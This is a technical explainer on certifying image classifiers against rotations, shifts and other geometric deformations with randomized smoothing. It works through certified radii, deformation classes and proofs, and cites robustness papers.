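# Certifying image classifiers against geometric deformations: what a guarantee over deformation parameters means

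## Why certify over angles and shifts instead of pixel differences

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "frog". Nearly all classifiers in use are neural networks, and small changes to a picture can change their answers. For example, an attacker can add a carefully chosen amount of brightness to each pixel, or a tilted camera can rotate the whole scene by a few degrees. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's answer stays the same for every picture in a stated set around a given one.

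Most published certificates describe the set of images they cover by how much the pixel values may change. Since about 2019, a smaller line of research has described this set by the parameters of a movement: an angle of rotation, the two components of a shift, or the six coefficients of an affine map (any combination of rotating, scaling, shearing and shifting). A family of such movements, indexed by its parameters, is called a deformation class.

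### Pixel distances and certificates

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values, which here run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Reading the grid row by row gives a vector x with one entry per pixel, or three per pixel for a colour picture. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and become vectors of 3,072 numbers. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, become vectors of 150,528 numbers at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels.

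The L2 norm of the vector of changes between two pictures is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The same L2 distance can come from changing a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, change ten pixels by about a third of the brightness range, or change a thousand pixels by about 3%.

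A pixel-norm certificate for a classifier F at an image x is a proof that F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ with norm at most r. The largest r for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius. Testing a classifier with attacks gives no such guarantee, because someone may later find a better attack, as happened with most early defences that came without proofs. A certification method is sound if it never certifies an image for which a counterexample exists. Sound methods may still fail to certify a safe image, and the ones that work on large networks often do.

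A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays constant, but that answer may be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the gap between certification and security, gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label at the same confidence for every input. This classifier is certified on every input but is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of at least the stated size.

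### Randomized smoothing with pixel noise

Randomized smoothing was the first technique to provide pixel-norm certificates on ImageNet, and several deformation methods reuse its mathematics. It turns an ordinary trained network f, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g without access to the network's inner workings. For an input x, g(x) is the label that f returns most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every entry of x.

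Suppose that f, fed with these noisy copies, returns its most frequent label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at x + δ for every δ whose L2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of standard normal values falls below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

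The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Adding δ to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that give label A to a share pA of the original cloud, the one whose share falls the most after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It gives label A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the moved cloud, which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Since the actual network could be this one, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

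Nobody can compute pA exactly, because that would mean evaluating f on infinitely many noisy copies. The certification procedure instead draws a small first batch, typically 100 copies, to estimate which label is most frequent. It then draws a second batch, typically 100,000 copies, counts how often that label comes up and computes a lower confidence bound on pA. It uses one minus that bound as an upper bound on pB. If the bound on pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and a radius, and the chance that g is not constant within that radius is at most α, which experimenters usually set to 0.001.

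Plain prediction needs fewer copies, but it can also abstain when the leading label is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can cause abstentions, but not a wrong label, by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied.

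The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. In the best case, all n copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the smallest p still credible at level α satisfies pⁿ = α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8. No image can therefore receive a radius above about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives every input the same label. Ten times as many samples raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

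A larger σ raises the largest radius that can be certified, but the added noise also makes images harder to classify. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The result at 3.0 required σ = 1, which lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

### A stroke that moves by one pixel

A vertical white stroke on a black image, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, looks much like a handwritten "1". Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from white to black and another 20 from black to white, so the pixel difference δ has 40 entries of size 1. Its L2 norm is √40, about 6.3, and its L-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible value. At σ = 0.5, the smoothing ceiling is an L2 norm of about 1.9, which is too small to cover this shift.

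More computation does not close this gap, because raising the ceiling to 6.3 at σ = 0.5 would take on the order of 10³⁷ samples. One could instead raise σ to about 1.7 and keep 100,000 samples, but then f would have to give the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies, even though the noise on a pixel would typically be larger than the whole range from black to white.

Higher resolution does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that larger images tolerate more noise, and doubling the resolution in both directions allows a σ about twice as large, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the same movement of the scene then changes four times as many pixels, so its L2 norm also doubles. Lower contrast does not help much either. In a colour photograph, moving a single edge 200 pixels tall by one pixel produces an L2 distance of about 7.3, even with a brightness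 step of only 0.3 in all three channels.

A worse problem, which no better proof technique could remove, is that a pixel-norm certificate large enough to cover the one-pixel shift would also guarantee that the classifier labels a blank image "1". Erasing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, an L2 distance of about 4.5, so the blank image is closer to the original than the shifted "1" is. The L2 distance also carries almost no information about how far anything moved. It measures how much brightness changed, so shifting the stroke by ten pixels gives the same distance, 6.3, as shifting it by one.

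### From pixel changes to parameters

To certify movements directly, one first has to write a deformation down exactly. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, do it in two steps. The first is a coordinate map T(p) = p + v(p), which sends each pixel position p to the place in the original image where its new value comes from. For a rotation by the angle θ about the centre, the displacement v at position (n, m) has the components

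n(cos θ − 1) − m sin θ and n sin θ + m(cos θ − 1).

The rotation angle θ alone determines the displacement of every pixel. At 10 degrees, a pixel 16 positions from the centre moves by about 2.8 positions, while pixels near the centre hardly move.

T(p) rarely lands on a grid point, so the second step is to interpolate a value at T(p). The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding pixels and gives nearer ones more weight. Shifting the white stroke by half a pixel then replaces one column of white with two neighbouring columns of mid-grey, which gives an L2 distance of about 3.2. In general, a shift by a fraction t of a pixel changes 40 entries by t each, so the best possible radius at σ = 0.5 covers shifts of up to 0.3 pixels. Interpolation also blurs the image, so two half-pixel shifts in a row do not exactly equal one whole-pixel shift.

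Some points T(p) fall outside the original image. When a square photograph is turned by 30 degrees, its new corners need values that the camera never recorded, and a padding rule supplies them. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), a framework for certifying against rotation, scaling, blur and other changes, uses black for scaling and a mirrored border for shifts. Other experimenters let the image wrap around, so pixels that leave on the right reappear on the left. The padding rule is part of the deformation, so a proof about rotations with black corners does not automatically carry over to rotations with mirrored ones.

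Let φ(x, α) stand for the image that results from deforming x with parameter α, interpolation and padding included. The two kinds of certificate then look like this:

- Pixel-norm certificate: F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.
- Parameter certificate: F(φ(x, α)) = F(x) for every α in S.

S is a set of parameters, for instance all angles from −30 to 30 degrees. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the attacker may choose any parameter in S but can change nothing else. Pixel distance does not appear in the guarantee. Some parameter certificates contain a norm, but it measures the change in the parameters. Alfarra and colleagues, for example, add the random noise to the angle or shift instead of the pixels and get the same radius formula, in units of angle or shift.

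One reason to certify over angles and shifts is that ordinary movements change an image by far more than any pixel radius that anyone can certify. Cullen and colleagues also think rotations and translations are unlikely to fall within the usual pixel-norm threat models, and they worry that users who hear "certifiably robust" will assume the guarantee covers these changes.

Another reason is that geometric deformations have few parameters. A rotation has one, a shift has two and a general affine map has six, whereas even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Checking every whole-degree angle from −30 to 30 takes 61 evaluations, but checking every combination of pixel values is infeasible at any spacing. Li and colleagues remark that such a grid of angles is not a proof, because the classifier could fail between two grid points. But bounding the classifier's behaviour between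 neighbouring angles is far easier than bounding it throughout a space of thousands of dimensions.

The remaining reason is that a person can judge whether a range of angles preserves the label. A photograph of a car rotated by 10 degrees still shows a car, so the classifier should give the same answer. S has to be chosen sensibly, because a handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, and a certificate over all angles would certify a mistake for one of the two digits. Nobody can judge by inspection whether the label is preserved across a ball of radius 6.3 in pixel space, which contains both the "1" and the blank image.

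Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that researchers still mostly assess robustness with small pixel-level changes that lack semantic meaning. Their own certificates apply the smoothing radius to the latent code of an image generator, the vector of numbers from which the generator produces a picture. They call changes to this code "geometric", although none of its coordinates is an angle or a shift measured in degrees or pixels.

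### How undefended models fare

Rotating an image can often make an ordinary classifier mislabel it. In an early test, Li and colleagues took a network trained only for accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which labelled 88.6% of 500 test images correctly. They then rotated each image by 100 random angles within 30 degrees either way and counted it as correct only if the network labelled all 100 versions correctly. Accuracy fell to 21.6%, or to 65.6% when the rotations stayed within 10 degrees. An ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 40.0% under rotations within 30 degrees. Because the test samples only 100 angles, the share of images labelled correctly at every angle in the range can be lower than these figures but not higher.

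Those networks are old, and newer ones were trained on far more data. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, rotated ImageNet pictures by a random multiple of 45 degrees and measured the accuracy of three classifiers: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT, a vision transformer; and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. As a control, they also turned each rotated picture back by the known angle before classifying it, which shows how much accuracy is lost only because rotating and cropping destroy part of the image.

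| Classifier | Upright | Rotated | Rotated, then turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 49.0% | 70.8% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 58.8% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 67.0% | 75.3% |

CLIP handles rotation best, but it still loses 10 points, and destroyed image content accounts for less than 2 of them. These results are averages over one random rotation per picture, and about one picture in eight stays upright by chance. This test is therefore much milder than one that requires the right answer at a hundred angles, so the difference between 67.0% and 21.6% does not measure progress.

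A quarter turn maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself, so neither interpolation nor padding can cause the errors it produces. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests this rotation on DINOv2, a widely used vision model, using a linear readout that assigns a class to every region of a photograph. The overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a quarter turn, even though the model's features were turned back before the readout. After a shift with wrap-around, the overlap was 0.760.

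Chat models that accept pictures show a related weakness. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked several of them whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated photographs but only 85% of the rotated sketches and 70% of the rotated handwritten characters. These figures measure matching rather than classification accuracy, and the models tested already have successors. More relevantly for classifiers, they also found that the internal features of CLIP, DINOv2 and a third image encoder, SigLIP, differ more from those of the upright character as the rotation angle grows.

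Shifts that few people would notice can also cause errors. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tried every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, with wrap-around, on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. They counted a picture as correct only if the classifier was right at all 169 positions. By this measure, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small, a transformer, and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller XCiT-Nano. They also tested a variant of XCiT-Small whose architecture guarantees the same answer under any whole-pixel shift with wrap-around. Its accuracy stayed at 81.3% on that test but fell to 78.2% on a grid of half-pixel steps, which the guarantee does not cover.

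## Choosing a deformation class and reading its radius

A deformation class defines how parameters determine each pixel's displacement, so the meaning of a certified radius depends on the class. Common classes range from rotation, with one parameter, to the free vector field, with two per pixel. Alfarra and colleagues certify all of them with one smoothing formula.

The coordinates here run from −1 to 1 in each direction, with the origin at the centre of the image. One unit is therefore half the image width, or 14 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits in images 28 pixels wide), 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on ImageNet. The pixel at (n, m) takes its new value from the point (n + u, m + v).

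| Class | Parameters | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | t₁ | t₂ |
| Rotation | 1 | n(cos θ − 1) − m sin θ | n sin θ + m(cos θ − 1) |
| Scaling | 1 | (α − 1)n | (α − 1)m |
| Affine | 6 | an + bm + e | cn + dm + f |
| Truncated cosine, k by k | 2k² | weighted sum of k² wave patterns | a second such sum |
| Free vector field | 2 per pixel | any value at each pixel | any value at each pixel |

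The affine class contains the three above it. For example, setting a = d = α − 1 and the other coefficients to zero gives a scaling. The free vector field contains every other class, but it needs 2,048 parameters on CIFAR-10 and 100,352 on ImageNet.

The scene moves the opposite way from u and v. With α = 1.2, the pixel values come from a wider area, so the scene shrinks. Other tools start from the movement of the scene and invert it, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) do in *Certified geometric robustness*, which is intended for detecting runways from a landing aircraft. The choice of convention makes no difference for a symmetric range of angles, but it does for scaling. A factor between 0.8 and 1.2 gives objects between 83% and 125% of their original size under the first convention, and between 80% and 120% under the second.

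### Smooth warps from a few cosines

Affine maps keep straight lines straight, so they cannot describe a curling page or a pen stroke that bends. The truncated discrete cosine transform can. It builds the displacement from wave patterns:

u(n, m) = Σ ξᵢⱼ · cos(iπ(n + 1)/2) · cos(jπ(m + 1)/2), with i and j running from 0 to k − 1.

A second set of coefficients gives v in the same way. Implementations differ in the constant that multiplies each pattern. The fraction of the way across the image is (n + 1)/2, so i is the number of half-waves across the image.

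The pattern with i = j = 0 is constant and shifts the whole image. The pattern with i = 1 and j = 0 falls smoothly from 1 at one edge to −1 at the opposite edge, and the pattern with i = 0 and j = 1 does the same along the other axis. Both are close to straight ramps, so they can approximate stretches, shears and small rotations. The pattern with i = j = 1 pushes one pair of diagonally opposite corners one way and the other pair the opposite way, which no affine map can do. These four patterns, used once for u and once for v, make up the eight-parameter class (k = 2) that Alfarra and colleagues use in their experiments.

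Low frequencies give smooth warps because neighbouring pixels receive nearly the same displacement. If a pattern moves pixels by up to 2 positions on a 32 by 32 image and has one half-wave across the image, the displacements of two neighbours differ by at most 0.2 pixels. With 31 half-waves, the most the grid can hold, neighbours near the middle move in opposite directions and their displacements differ by almost 4 pixels, which scrambles the picture. At k = 32 the cosines can reproduce any field, so the class is again the free vector field.

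A radius in cosine coefficients is hard to read, as Alfarra and colleagues concede. They show random sample images from the certified region, but these are typical cases and can easily miss the most distorted ones. The displacement that a radius allows also depends heavily on the constant in front of each pattern. On MNIST, a coefficient of 0.2 on the constant pattern shifts the image by 2.8 pixels if every pattern has a peak height of 1. If each pattern is scaled so that its squared values sum to 1 over the grid, another common choice, the same coefficient shifts the image by 0.1 pixels. A certificate of this kind should therefore state the constant, and preferably a bound on the displacement too. With k = 2 and a peak height of 1, no pixel moves by more than twice the radius, so a radius of 0.2 allows at most 5.6 pixels, reached at a corner.

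### Reading an affine radius

An affine certificate with radius R covers every map for which √(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²) ≤ R. To find out what this allows, one substitutes the coefficients of a familiar movement:

- A rotation by θ has norm 2√2 · sin(θ/2).
- A scaling by α has norm √2 · |α − 1|.
- A shift has its own length as its norm, in units of half the image width.

On MNIST, R = 0.3 therefore allows a rotation of 12.2 degrees, a change of 21% in α or a shift of 4.2 pixels. It does not allow all of them together, because they draw on the same budget. For a rotation combined with a shift, the squares of the two norms add up:

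| Rotation | Norm of the rotation | Shift still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4.2 pixels |
| 4° | 0.099 | 4.0 pixels |
| 8° | 0.197 | 3.2 pixels |
| 10° | 0.247 | 2.4 pixels |
| 12° | 0.296 | 0.7 pixels |

A given radius allows the same rotation angle at any image size, but the shift it allows in pixels grows with the image's width. On ImageNet, the largest average radius that Alfarra and colleagues plot is 0.08, which allows a rotation of 3.2 degrees or a shift of 9 pixels.

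For a pure rotation, scaling or shift, the affine norm equals the distance an image corner moves, measured in half-widths. At R = 0.3 on MNIST, each of these moves the corner by up to 4.2 pixels. Some other maps move it further for the same norm. The worst case puts equal weight on a, b and e and moves one corner by √3 · R, or 7.3 pixels.

The radius must also be below 1 for the guarantee to make sense. Setting a = −1 and everything else to zero gives every pixel in a row the value at the middle of that row, so the image becomes horizontal stripes. This deformation has norm 1, so a certificate of that size for an image of a car would guarantee that the classifier still labels the stripes as a car.

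### Composite deformations

The same substitution works for combined movements, as long as the combination is affine. One writes out its six coefficients, finds their largest norm over the stated ranges, and counts an image as certified if its radius is at least that large. Alfarra and colleagues do this for two cases.

The first is a shear by a factor s followed by a rotation by θ, with s between 0 and 0.02 and θ between −2 and 2 degrees. The squared norm simplifies to

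s² − 2s · sin θ + 4 − 4 cos θ.

The sum is largest at s = 0.02 and θ = −2°, where it is 0.0004 + 0.0014 + 0.0024 = 0.0042. The required radius is its square root, 0.0651. Rotating by 2° the other way partly undoes the shear, so a radius of 0.038 would then be enough.

The second case combines a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a scaling factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and a shift with t₁² + t₂² ≤ 0.1, which is about 4.4 pixels on MNIST and 5.1 on CIFAR-10. The squared norm is now

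2 + 2α² − 4α · cos θ + t₁² + t₂².

At 10 degrees and α = 1.2, rotation and scaling contribute 0.153 to the squared radius and the shift adds 0.1, so the required radius is √0.253 = 0.503. Both of the paper's figures are correct. But if the coordinate map applies the shift before the scaling, the scaling also enlarges the shift, and the same three ranges need a radius of 0.545.

Covering a box of ranges with a ball in this way is valid but stricter than necessary. The ball has to reach the box's farthest corner, so it also includes deformations outside the box. A ball of radius 0.503 contains pure rotations of up to 20.5 degrees and, on MNIST, pure shifts of up to 7 pixels. If the smoothed classifier mislabels an image rotated by 15 degrees, that image cannot receive the certificate, even though the stated range stops at 10 degrees.

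### What generality costs

The free vector field contains every other class, so one certificate could in principle cover them all, but even a small shift of the whole image has a large norm. The norm is the square root of the summed squared displacements of all pixels. Shifting a 32 by 32 image by 2 pixels gives each of its 1,024 pixels a squared displacement of 4, so the sum is 4,096 and the norm is 64. For an image of M by N pixels, a 2-pixel shift has norm 2√(MN). Alfarra and colleagues give √(2MN) instead, which would be 45 here and corresponds to a shift of 1.4 pixels. By understating the norm, this error weakens their argument that vector-field certificates cover only imperceptible deformations.

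They report their vector-field results at a radius of 2 pixels, which on CIFAR-10 covers a uniform shift of one sixteenth of a pixel. Even the largest average radius in their CIFAR-10 plots, 14.6, covers a uniform shift of less than half a pixel.

More noise would not help, because the smoothing ceiling is about 3.8σ and reaching a radius of 64 would take a σ of at least 17 pixels. Each pixel's value would then come from an independent random location, typically more than half an image width away. Certifying the same 2-pixel shift within the translation class takes a σ of only about 0.53 pixels, and that noise moves the whole image together.

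With the free field, as with pixel norms, a change that erases the digit can have a smaller norm than one that only shifts it. If each of the 20 pixels in the white stroke that resembles a "1" takes its value from a black neighbour and all other pixels stay the same, the stroke disappears. This field has norm √20, about 4.5, whereas shifting a whole MNIST-sized image by one pixel has norm 28. Any free-field certificate that covers the shift therefore also guarantees that the classifier labels the blank image a "1".

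Changing the norm solves part of this. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, limit the largest displacement of any pixel, so a 2-pixel shift counts as 2 at every image size. Erasing the stroke still counts as 1, the same as a one-pixel shift. They therefore also limit the flow, the largest difference between the displacements of neighbouring pixels in either coordinate. A shift has flow 0 and erasing the stroke has flow 1, so a flow limit below 1 excludes the blank image and keeps the shift.

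Rotations still need a large radius in these units, and Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for them. Their reasons are that pixels far from the centre move a long way and that a singularity at the centre makes the flow large. The first reason is right, since turning a CIFAR-10 image by 10 degrees moves its corners by 3.8 pixels. The second does not follow from their definition of flow, because the difference in displacement between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in a rotated image. That difference is sin θ, or 0.17 at 10 degrees, which may still be too large for their smooth-field bounds to handle.

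These points favour the smallest deformation class that contains the expected movements. For a camera that can only tilt, a rotation certificate is enough, and adding five more parameters would make the proof harder without making the camera any safer.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, do not choose a deformation class. They grant that predefined families are interpretable but object that the guarantee covers only the deformations listed in advance. For each image, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in the training data, work out the directions in which these vary, and add noise in proportion to that variation. On 100 face photographs, at a noise scale of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, against 45% with equal noise in all directions. The two certificates cover regions of different shape and size, so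 the gap does not mean that the classifier became more robust against any one set of changes. The region certified by their method also extends in at most 500 of the many thousands of directions in image space. A rotated copy of the photograph will usually lie outside it, and the certificate cannot be restated as a guarantee over degrees of rotation.

### Degrees against pixels

When a norm combines angles and shifts, the choice of coordinates implicitly sets how much a shift counts relative to an angle. With coordinates from −1 to 1, a one-pixel shift has the same affine norm as a rotation of 2.9 degrees on MNIST, 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 degrees on ImageNet. If positions were measured in pixels, a one-pixel shift would have norm 1, the same as a rotation of 41 degrees. A radius of 0.3 would still allow rotations of up to 12.2 degrees, but the largest allowed shift on MNIST would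 drop from 4.2 pixels to 0.3.

*Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) gives an exchange rate between rotation and shift in its ImageNet experiments. It divides the rotation parameter by half the image diagonal to get the angle in radians, so one unit of rotation moves the corner by about one pixel, while one unit of shift moves the whole image by one pixel. The affine norm on [−1, 1] implies the same rate. This rate is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the movements, but a camera on a loose mount may well turn by 10 degrees and hardly shift.

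Smoothing allows other rates, because the noise can have a different standard deviation for each parameter. Dividing every parameter by its own standard deviation turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise, for which the usual proof applies, and multiplying back turns the certified ball into an ellipsoid. Niazi and colleagues use the same step for their data-driven directions. For a rotation and a shift of length t, the guarantee becomes

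√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t/σ_t)²) ≤ ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ_θ = 10 degrees, σ_t = 2 pixels, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28. The certificate covers rotations of up to 12.8 degrees alone, translations of up to 2.6 pixels alone, and combinations in between. One has to choose both standard deviations before certifying. A larger σ_θ does not necessarily increase the certified angle, because the network must also classify images rotated over a wider range of angles.

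A certified region need not be a ball or an ellipsoid. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) checks a condition at one parameter value, and if it holds, the proof covers every value on a path from there back to the unaltered image. Repeating the check at many values maps out the certified region. Range certificates don't require a conversion between degrees and pixels, because each parameter has its own interval, such as ±10 degrees and ±2 pixels.

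### Separate certificates for rotation and shift

A certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees and another for horizontal shifts of up to 4 pixels do not cover combinations of the two. In a plane with the angle on one axis and the shift on the other, the certificates cover two line segments that cross at the original image. A 5-degree rotation combined with a 2-pixel shift lies on neither segment. Covering all such combinations with rotation certificates would require a separate certificate for every shifted copy of the image.

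Smoothing adds a further obstacle because the two certificates apply to different classifiers. The first classifier averages the network's answers over random angles, and the second averages them over random shifts. Someone who deploys one classifier loses the other's guarantee.

Bounja and Sakat show why, with bilinear interpolation, the combined effect of small movements can't be estimated by measuring each effect alone and adding them. A pixel of brightness 1 between two black ones drops to 0.7 if a rotation moves its sampling point 0.3 pixels to the right, or if a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left. Adding the two losses would put the pixel's value at 0.4. But when both movements are applied in one resampling step, they cancel and the pixel keeps its value of 1.

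The interpolation rule causes this error because blur depends on the absolute size of the displacement, which puts a kink in the rule at zero. The error shrinks only in proportion to the movement, so small movements do not make it negligible. With bicubic interpolation, a smoother rule without this kink, they found the effect largely disappears. Adding the separate effects can also understate the risk of misclassification. If blurring a pixel happens to favour the correct label, the sum counts that benefit twice, even where the movements cancel and leave the pixel unblurred.

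Bounja and Sakat looked for cases where this matters in a real network. For nine CIFAR-10 images, they found two rotations and two shifts whose four combinations gave a crosswise pattern in the correct label's lead over one rival. In one image, the first rotation gave a lead of −0.25 with the first shift and 0.21 with the second, while the second rotation gave 0.20 and −0.34. If the lead were a rotation effect plus a shift effect, the two diagonals of this two-by-two table would have the same sum, but they sum to −0.59 and 0.41.

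They also searched 512 other CIFAR-10 images for harmful combinations, limited to rotations of 0.2 degrees and shifts of 0.1 pixels along each axis. A formula that includes the interaction led to 51 label changes, and one that adds separate effects led to 41. Eleven of the changes appeared only with the first formula and one only with the second. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-style photographs, where the error in predicting whether a label would change fell from 11.97% to 10.23%. Extrapolating from the network's outputs after a tiny step in each direction gave a slightly lower error of 10.00%.

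Bounja and Sakat's result shows a risk in building a joint guarantee from one-parameter measurements, because even perfect knowledge of each movement alone leaves out part of the first-order effect of the two together. They do not offer a certificate, since they have no bound on the formula's error at the sizes they test.

A joint certificate has to cover the combinations directly, and the loss in certified accuracy depends heavily on which deformations are combined. Korzh and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. Adding brightness changes of up to 0.2 either way lowered this only to 46%. Contrast changes are much harder to combine with shifts. Certified accuracy was 68% for contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4 alone, but 9% for factors between 0.8 and 1.2 combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels. Korzh and colleagues attribute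 this to too much smoothing, because with both kinds of noise the correct label often gets less than half of the vote and their proof then doesn't apply.

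## Computing a certificate by averaging over random deformations

Alfarra and colleagues can use one formula for every deformation class because they add the noise to the positions from which pixels take their values, or to the parameters that determine those positions.

### Definitions and theorem

Let I(x, q) be the image whose pixels take their values from the image x at the positions q, with bilinear interpolation. If p is the list of all grid positions, then I(x, p) is x itself. The base classifier f returns one number between 0 and 1 for each class. For the free vector field, the smoothed classifier is

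ĝ(x; ψ) = average of f(I(x, p + ψ + ε)) over random ε.

Here ψ is a displacement field, and ε adds an independent random displacement to both coordinates of every pixel. For a class with parameters φ and displacements v(p; φ), the smoothed classifier is

g̃(x; φ) = average of f(I(x, p + v(p; φ + ε))) over random ε.

Now ε has only one entry per parameter. For rotation, it is a single random angle applied to the whole image. In both cases the predicted label is the class with the highest average.

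Let pA be the highest average when ψ is zero and pB the second highest. Theorem 1 of Alfarra and colleagues guarantees that the label stays the same for every field ψ that satisfies

- ‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ(pA − pB), if each entry of ε is uniform between −λ and λ, or
- ‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), if each entry is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

The L1 norm ‖ψ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ψ. Corollary 1 gives the same two bounds for a change ξ in the parameters φ.

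### Proof for one parameter

For rotation with uniform noise, the proof takes a few lines. Let s(t) be the number that f gives to some class when the clean image is turned by the angle t. The smoothed classifier with its centre at φ gives this class the value

h(φ) = (1/2λ) · ∫ s(t) dt, with t running from φ − λ to φ + λ.

The value of h is the average of s over a window of width 2λ. Moving the centre from 0 to d removes the strip from −λ to −λ + d and adds the strip from λ to λ + d. Since s lies between 0 and 1, its integral over a strip of width d lies between 0 and d. The integrals over the two strips therefore differ by at most d, so h changes by at most d/(2λ).

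The leading class can lose at most this much and any other class can gain at most this much. The leader stays ahead as long as

pA − d/(2λ) > pB + d/(2λ), which means d < λ(pA − pB).

No larger radius follows from pA and pB alone, because the two classes tie at exactly this distance if the network gives the leading label throughout the strip that drops out and the runner-up throughout the strip that comes in.

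With several parameters, the same argument bounds the rate of change along each axis, which gives a slightly conservative bound in the L1 norm. Li and colleagues derive the exact condition for uniform noise, which is that the product of the factors 1 − |ξᵢ|/(2λ) must exceed 1 − (pA − pB)/2. For shifts with λ = 2 pixels and pA − pB = 0.9, the L1 bound allows a diagonal shift of 0.9 pixels along each axis, and the exact condition allows 1.03.

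A Gaussian has no edges, so the proof is different. As with pixel noise, the worst case is a network that switches labels at a sharp boundary. For any s, Φ⁻¹ of the average is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most d/σ when the centre moves by d. The leader's value can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most d/σ each, so the two cannot become equal before d reaches the Gaussian radius.

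Neither proof uses any property of rotation. The network, the interpolation and the padding are all part of s, which can be any function with values between 0 and 1. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, earlier obtained the same Gaussian radius, but only for transformations whose parameters add when the transformations are composed. Alfarra and colleagues do not need this condition because they move the centre of the noise instead of deforming the image a second time.

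### From a trained network to a radius

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a deformation class and some candidate values of λ or σ. For each value, train a network on images deformed by random draws from that distribution.
2. Choose the value to deploy. With uniform noise, λ has to be larger than the largest parameter one wants to certify.
3. As with pixel noise, use 100 random draws to pick the candidate label and 100,000 fresh ones to bound pA and pB at a failure probability of 0.001.
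4. Insert both bounds into the formula for the radius.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer residual network for 30 epochs. Certification on CIFAR-10 took from 8.7 seconds for shifts to 16 seconds for cosine warps. These times are presumably per image, since certifying each image requires more than 100,000 evaluations of the network.

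Suppose a rotation classifier uses uniform noise with λ = 30 degrees, and sampling gives pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05. The certified radius is 30 · 0.9 = 27 degrees. With the same probabilities and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 on the affine coefficients, the radius is 0.1 · (1.645 + 1.645) = 0.33. On MNIST, this radius covers a pure rotation of up to 13.4 degrees or a pure shift of up to 4.6 pixels.

### Uniform or Gaussian noise

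Since pA − pB is at most 1, a radius certified with uniform noise can never exceed λ, regardless of the network or the number of samples. This limit matters little for angles, because rotations don't go beyond 180 degrees in either direction. Shifts, affine coefficients and cosine coefficients have no natural limit, so Alfarra and colleagues use Gaussian noise for them.

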